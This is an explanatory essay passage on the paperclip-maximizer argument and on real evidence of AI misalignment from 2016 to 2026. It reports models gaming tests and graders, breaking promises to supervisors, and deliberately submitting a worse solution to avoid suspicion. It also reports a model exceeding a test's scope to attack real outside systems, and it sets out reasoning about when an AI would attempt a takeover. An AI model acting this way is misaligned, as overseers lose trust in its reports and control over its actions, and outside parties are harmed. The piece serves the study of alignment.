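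The argument fails if an object's value falls faster than its size. Suppose a one-kilogram iron object scores 100 points and a half-kilogram one scores only 25. Two small objects then score 50, so the agent makes the big one. People's preferences often work this way; few people, for example, would trade a house for a thousand dollhouses. So the guess about squiggles assumes a goal that rewards the number of objects much more than what they are like.

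Yudkowsky cared only that the result would be worthless, so neither its size nor the simplicity of the goals mattered to him. He said it would not shock him if such machines had far more complicated goals than humans do. Training might create preferences much faster than evolution did, and some of them might survive when the machine thought them over. Detailed accidents in the machine's first attempts at reflection might also become permanent. Neither route fits Ngo's picture of goals shrinking as intelligence grows. Both men concluded that the machine ends up wanting something of no value, and Ngo said he used squiggles because they are an unusually clean example of that.

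### Values that are almost right

If complicated goals can be as worthless as simple ones, the case for worry can't depend on the goal being simple. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* instead claims that losing even one human value could make the future worthless. Readers take a broader lesson from the essay, that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce worthless results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, examined that lesson in *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024).

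The best general argument Carlsmith found starts with two scoring rules, one right and one slightly wrong, that agree well enough on the options people ordinarily consider. A very powerful agent searches a vastly larger space of options, where the two rules may be unrelated. If they are, the option that scores highest under the wrong rule is no better by the right one than an option picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worth nothing to us. Carlsmith called this argument far from airtight, because somebody still has to explain when and why the rules stop agreeing. He also passed on the AI researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual because they remove boredom, or contact with reality, entirely, while most small errors would get each value slightly wrong.

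Carlsmith then applied the argument to people. Some of his friends would be happy with a future that repeated the best possible experience forever, which Yudkowsky regards as a ruined future. Two utilitarians might agree about nearly everything but have slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure, so that each would fill the galaxies with stuff the other thinks is worthless. If tiny differences are enough, most humans are paperclip maximizers relative to one another. Carlsmith did not believe this, and thought many people would create something far better than paperclips. But if ordinary differences between people don't make the future worthless, the argument needs a reason why an AI's differences would be larger or of a worse kind. There may well be one, since an AI has a different body, history and way of learning, but the general argument doesn't supply it.

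Carlsmith also concluded from the comparison that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with total power. People with different values live together partly because none of them can take everything. A reader of the essay added that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be a disaster, which it doesn't seem to be.

### A railway with one bad setting

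Cross and colleagues modeled the question mathematically. In their simplest model, researchers train an agent until its values agree with human values over nearly all possible states of the world, and then let it optimize. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach, and the trains collide if both turn.

| What the trains do | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
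|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about only one of the four settings, but it is the one that matters. How bad this is depends on how hard the agent optimizes. Under one rule that Cross and colleagues use, the probability of each setting is proportional to e^(*k* × value), where *k* stands for the agent's power. If all four settings start out equally likely, the trains crash 25 percent of the time when *k* is 0, 31 percent when it is 1, 70 percent when it is 10, and almost always when it is 100.

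More switches make testing harder. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible states, so an agent can agree with us on about 99.9999 percent of them and still be wrong about the worst one. Cross and colleagues prove that when humans regard no state as perfect, only a test that demands complete agreement can exclude every catastrophic agent. In a version with a continuous range of states, no test that tolerates any error is strict enough. Their proof takes the human values and adds a spike at the worst possible state, so narrow that it barely affects the test result.

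They also consider an agent that cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently. A restaurant AI might value both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. If it cares slightly too much about the number of meals, it may do no great harm, but with some weights it would give up satisfaction completely to serve as many cheap meals as possible. An AI with a complete list of human values could therefore still be unsafe if it weighs them wrongly.

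These theorems show that disastrous goals can pass a strict test, but not that training tends to find them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the spiked goal in their proof unnatural and expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be close to human ones. To judge how likely disastrous goals are, one would have to know what sorts of goals training tends to produce, which is the question Ngo was trying to answer.

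How the errors are distributed matters too. If true quality runs from 0 to 100 and a measure of it is never off by more than 5 points, even an exhaustive search for the highest score will find something with a quality of at least 90. Rare, enormous errors cause the trouble. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimizing hard for a measure stays useful if extreme values of the real goal are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the harm can be unlimited even when the errors average zero and are usually small. In the case it constructs, the largest errors occur with the worst outcomes. Nobody knows whether the goals of trained systems have errors distributed that way.

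Cross and colleagues recommend building agents that optimize less, such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. A quantilizer choosing from the top 1 percent of the million-odd railway settings would pick the single disastrous one about once in 10,000 tries, while a maximizer would pick it every time. The drawback is that a quantilizer also misses the best setting nearly every time.

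### What the paperclip adds to the picture

In a later essay, Carlsmith complained that using the paperclip maximizer as the standard image of a misaligned AI brings in assumptions people stop noticing. The maximizer has only one value, wants the same pattern repeated, cares equally about all of future time, and values each new batch of resources as much as the last. A trained system might have none of these traits. He suggested comparing it instead with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is much less clear how much power such an AI would need before its behavior became terrible.

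The assumption about resources strongly affects whether the machine rebels. Suppose an AI can get 99 percent of what it wants with a modest share of the world, and needs the galaxies only for the last 1 percent. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. The machine in the original arithmetic would make the attempt with a one-in-a-million chance. But Carlsmith pointed out that even the easily satisfied AI would have some reason to take over if success were practically certain, so this reassurance holds only while people are strong enough to resist.

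Carlsmith also separated the machine's poor taste from its violence. In a companion essay, he imagined a sect of law-abiding people who spend their own money on paperclips and stack them neatly in their backyards. Most of us would leave them alone, as we do stamp collectors. He noted that paperclip maximizers resemble utilitarians in theory, since both would turn human bodies into something that scores better. A decent agent with unusual tastes would not, because it gives some weight to what others want. On this view, whether training produces a strange goal matters less than whether it also produces respect for other people, which the paperclip machine lacks by definition.

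### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case to a wide audience that trained AIs end up with arbitrary goals. They argue mainly from human evolution rather than from simplicity. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors for one result, leaving descendants, and produced creatures who use contraception. It gave us a taste for sugar and fat because they meant calories, and we invented ice cream and then sweeteners with hardly any calories. Nobody watching early humans could have predicted this from what evolution rewarded. In the same way, they argue, a company that trains an AI to please its customers will get a machine with strange preferences that happened to produce pleasing behavior in training but no longer do so when the machine has more options.

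Soares had earlier described the first minds people make as a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate part containing the goal. What such a mind ended up wanting would depend on how it resolved its inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that mistaken beliefs get corrected when their predictions fail, but nothing corrects a mistaken goal that worked well enough in training. This is a good reason to expect a machine's knowledge to converge on the truth while its goals go wrong. Carlsmith observed that the argument also applies to people. We too have conflicting drives and reflect on our values with nothing outside to correct us, yet we don't usually conclude that our neighbors will come to want something worthless.

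The comparison with evolution has a more direct weakness. AI developers have intentions, check their results and correct their course, and evolution did none of these. Developers are more like the breeders who made dogs friendly to people by repeatedly choosing friendly ones. One critic pressed MIRI, where both men work, to answer this objection, and complained of finding no answer in the material that accompanies the relevant chapter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised the objection before the book came out. It is a strong objection, but nobody has bred an animal much cleverer than its breeder and then given it control. Breeders work with animals they can overpower, and they can test an animal's friendliness in the conditions where it matters.

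Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, took a different approach to the book's argument about alien motivations. He believes that people can make increasingly powerful AIs safe enough to use by controlling both what the AIs want and what they can do. This approach could tolerate some strange preferences, as long as they don't lead an AI to turn on people in the situations it actually encounters. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can control a trained system's goals even that well. He has said that he does not trust present methods to reliably give an AI any goal its builders choose, even one it understands perfectly. The two disagree less about whether trained machines will have odd goals than about how much those goals will control their behavior, which people can begin to study in existing systems.

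## What trained systems have shown, 2016 to 2026

Trained systems have shown both outer and inner misalignment, and the best-known early case of each comes from a video game. In both cases, the program learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well.

### A boat and a coin

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the point is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. According to its report *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program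 still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

The program did what its reward favored, and the reward was at fault, so this is outer misalignment. It is about as close to the instruction reading as a game can come, although the program hadn't misread an order, because nobody had told it that it was in a race. OpenAI suggested having such programs imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish, or giving them a little human feedback.

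In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to dodge enemies to reach a coin. They gave the program a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which matched the goal they intended. But in every training level, the coin was against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program ran skillfully to the end of the level and missed the coin.

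This is inner misalignment, and a real counterpart of the imagined maze program that sought red things instead of doors. The unintended goal was hardly alien, though, because running to the end was the nearest substitute for getting the coin, and nothing in the training levels distinguished the two. The failure was also easy to correct. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random in training, the less often the program ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that a program trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere.

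### Goblins

Training a language model is more complicated. A company trains the model to predict text, then trains it on example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), and then uses reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* often assigns the reward. One odd preference made it through this process into a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar with them, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the release, and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. With GPT-5.4, references to these creatures increased again, mostly in metaphors.

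OpenAI traced the goblins to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy answers as in others. Developers had trained this personality with a reward for playful style, which unintentionally favored answers that mentioned creatures. When they compared answers to the same problem with and without creatures, the creature answers received higher scores in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined.

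A small advantage of this kind grows in the same way as one in natural selection. Suppose that 10 percent of answers mention goblins and score 7 on average, while the rest score 6, and that answers become more common in proportion to their scores:

new share = old share × (average score of goblin answers ÷ average score of all answers)

The share rises from 10 percent to 10 × 7 ÷ 6.1, or about 11.5 percent. After twenty rounds it is about 71 percent, though the graders never preferred goblins by more than one point. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that reinforcement learning follows a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how fast a trait spreads from how closely it is associated with reproductive success. The paper's estimates closely matched the results of training language models. A trait can therefore spread because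 it happens to accompany something the reward favors, even if the trait itself earns no reward.

Mentions of goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, in nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks this happened because later training reused some of the model's own answers as examples. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and it showed the same habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the developers added a written instruction to suppress it. They also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back.

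Nobody asked for mentions of goblins, and they are useless to a programmer, so the case resembles the training reading. But the reward did favor them, which is outer misalignment, and goblins never became a goal. OpenAI describes a habit of speech and reports no model that steered conversations toward goblins, concealed the habit or resisted its removal.

Inherited traits can still be difficult to remove. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits of Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in one very contrived test. Deleting the training prompts that seemed responsible did not remove these two traits, but having a different model write the answers to the same prompts did. The traits evidently came from whatever model had written the original answers, though the researchers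 could not identify them in any single answer. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, and Engels and Nanda's result suggests that such a filter may miss part of what causes a habit.

Yudkowsky described a misaligned machine's goal as seeming "randomly rolled", and one small experiment shows how much chance can change a model when its training has no set goal. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model made by the Chinese company Alibaba 60 times on the same questions in the same order, letting it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Two wordings of the request for a score were used for 30 runs each. One model ended up talking like a loyal Party member, another professed love for the universe, and another wrote hyphenated nonsense. One learned to announce that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls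 it a toy project, and because the model had no intended result to miss, the experiment is weak evidence of how far a company's training would stray. The models also differed in how they talked, and nobody tested whether they would pursue any goal.

### Learning to be bad

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the results of training language models to write insecure computer code. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, saying that humans should be enslaved, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

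Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training a model on a narrow task made it misbehave broadly but unevenly, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They tried several training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less broad misbehavior, but found no strong example. They could also partly predict which questions would go wrong from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so the training seems to have brought out something already there.

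The result fits neither reading of the paperclip story well. Nobody told the models to be hostile, which rules out the instruction reading. As in the training reading, they acquired a goal nobody requested, but enslaving humanity is not an arbitrary goal. Villains in stories often want it, and language models are trained on many such stories. One possible explanation is that training a model to sabotage its users' code makes it more likely to produce whatever a malicious character would say.

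Work on cheating gives this explanation some support. Models in reinforcement learning often find ways to score well without doing the task, such as tampering with the tests that check their code. The circling boat was a simple case of this behavior, called *reward hacking*. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave a model synthetic documents and then trained it in real coding environments where it could cheat. It went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. One remedy was *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. The model still cheats, but the training is less likely to link cheating with bad character. If the model were simply pursuing a high score, this instruction should make no difference.

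### Pleasing the grader

A model might instead come to aim at the grader's approval. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the models believed. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief they wanted to instill, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained one copy of a model on that set and another on a set with the preferences reversed, and had both write code. The choice of marks doesn't affect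 how the code runs. If each copy uses the marks its own grader is supposed to prefer, the grader's preference influences the model more than the leadership's does.

The researchers did not just state the preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognize a test and adjust its behavior. They checked the method on three models trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership, respectively, and it identified the target correctly in each case.

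They then applied it to stages of the training run behind o3, an OpenAI model, before any safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more and more as training went on, while comparisons that left the grader out changed little. In another test the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it broke it:

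| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled its odds of breaking a promise. Later, that belief multiplied the odds by about 68, and the model often mentioned the conflict in its written reasoning before it broke the promise.

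This is the best experimental support so far for the training reading. Nobody asked the model to serve the grader, yet it did so more as training continued, even against what it believed its developers wanted. The final goal of the AI that got away on its seventh attempt in Yudkowsky's account had also grown out of something that once concerned a reward counter. However, a wish for a grader's approval is much closer to what the developers did than a wish for squiggles. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, as Yudkowsky's AI does.

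*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one course project on one model, but it shows that reinforcement learning does not always have this result, at least in the amounts Olmo received.

One proposed explanation is that varied training tasks favor thinking about the grader. A trick for one kind of task earns reward only on that task, while working out what the grader will reward helps on every task. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, predicts this effect. Suppose that each rewarded round makes a strategy 1.1 times as common, that training lasts 200 rounds, and that thinking about the grader starts out a million times rarer than an ordinary trick. With only one kind of task, both strategies grow equally,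 and thinking about the grader stays a million times rarer. With twenty kinds of task, each trick is rewarded in ten rounds and grows 2.6-fold, while thinking about the grader is rewarded in all 200 and grows about 190 million-fold, ending up about 73 times as common as each trick. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for such calculations and makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computing.

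In CoinRun, training on more varied levels fixed the problem, because a program that ran to the end of the level missed the coin and lost its reward. That fix would not work on a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants, because the model would lose no reward in any environment the trainers added.

### Outside the test

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a standard cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left the model's internet connection on, as they usually did then, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and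 organizations.

Of these cases, this one looks most like the factory story. People set a harmless task, and the machine pursued it by means they would have forbidden. But other models given other tasks had not done this, so the question is what made this model ready to go so far.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, including Hubinger, examined whether training could explain such behavior. They gave a large Claude model extensive reinforcement learning in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulations based on the Institute's incident and a similar one, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies' systems to steal the answers, even after describing those systems as real. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered such an attack and decided against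 it on ethical grounds, but it attacked anyway. The version from before the model began cheating never attacked anything without permission.

Qi and colleagues tentatively concluded that cheating in training is a plausible cause of such incidents. If so, the two readings describe different stages of one failure. Training unintentionally produced a machine that would pursue a task too far, and the machine then did so when someone set it the exercise, as in the instruction reading. Better wording might have prevented a particular incident, but the model in the simulations could identify which systems were out of bounds.

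### One goal without limit

None of these systems behaved like a paperclip maximizer. The boat and the CoinRun program each had something like a single goal but could act only inside a game, while the language models can act in the world but have no single goal that anyone has found. The cheating Claude model attacked strangers' computers when there was a score to gain, and behaved well in tests that had no clear grader or no way to score by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the task in hand.

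That last limit has the same effect as a midnight deadline for making the million clips. The model did whatever helped with its current task and showed no sign of pursuing anything beyond it. To become dangerous in the way Bostrom described, it would have to pursue reward across tasks, giving up points today so that it could collect more next year.

The evidence that this hasn't happened is weaker than one would like. Qi and colleagues deliberately made a model misaligned and found that ordinary tests of its behavior barely showed it. Højmark and colleagues saw models identify a question about graders as a trap and answer it to suit whoever might be checking. They also cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The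 model hid what it had done for the sake of its score on one task, and nothing in the case shows a longer plan. However, a model with a longer plan might look much like these models.

### Have language models made the example obsolete?

Many people think the paperclip maximizer is a poor guide to the AI systems that have been built. Part of their case is Barnett's observation that language models usually do what the user meant, and experiments add to it. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, and when one goes wrong it does so in familiar human ways: it cheats on tests, flatters whoever is grading it, talks like a film villain or overuses a joke. Its aims also change with its circumstances. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, not as a trait it has everywhere. The takeover calculation needs one score that applies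 in every situation, and a model that attacks computers in one setting and politely helps in the next has no such score. Someone who first learned about AI from the paperclip machine would probably look for the wrong kinds of failure.

The counterargument is that the example was about the difference between knowing and caring, and that language models have made it more relevant. Bostrom had to imagine a machine that understood people and did not care, but some real models now state the rule correctly and then break it. The late o3 model recognized the conflict with its promise, and the cheating Claude model recognized that the systems were real. Their understanding came from human writing, and reinforcement learning changed what they did with it. AI companies are rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, so a model's humanlike beginnings may matter less over time.

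Another argument is that people want AI that can work on one aim for months, get around obstacles and stay on task, and a system whose aims shift with its surroundings will be bad at that. Developers will train out the inconsistency, or a capable system may do so itself, much as people who keep getting distracted try to stop. On this view, models with no fixed goal are a step toward models that have one.

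But pursuing a goal for months does not require caring about it above everything else forever. Human researchers finish long projects and move on to other things. A model might likewise learn to adopt the goal of each task and drop it when the task ends, which is roughly what the cheating Claude model did. It is uncertain whether this would hold for much longer tasks, since a year-long project gives an AI a reason to protect its resources and its own operation for that year.

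The criticism that the thought experiment is obsolete therefore weakens the factory version more than Yudkowsky's. His version predicts goals that nobody chose, and the o3 experiment found a modest one. It also predicts that such goals will end up worthless and unlimited, but there is little evidence of that so far in trained models. The most informative new evidence would be a model that gave up reward on one task to gain influence over later ones, or that tried to avoid retraining when no grader rewarded this.
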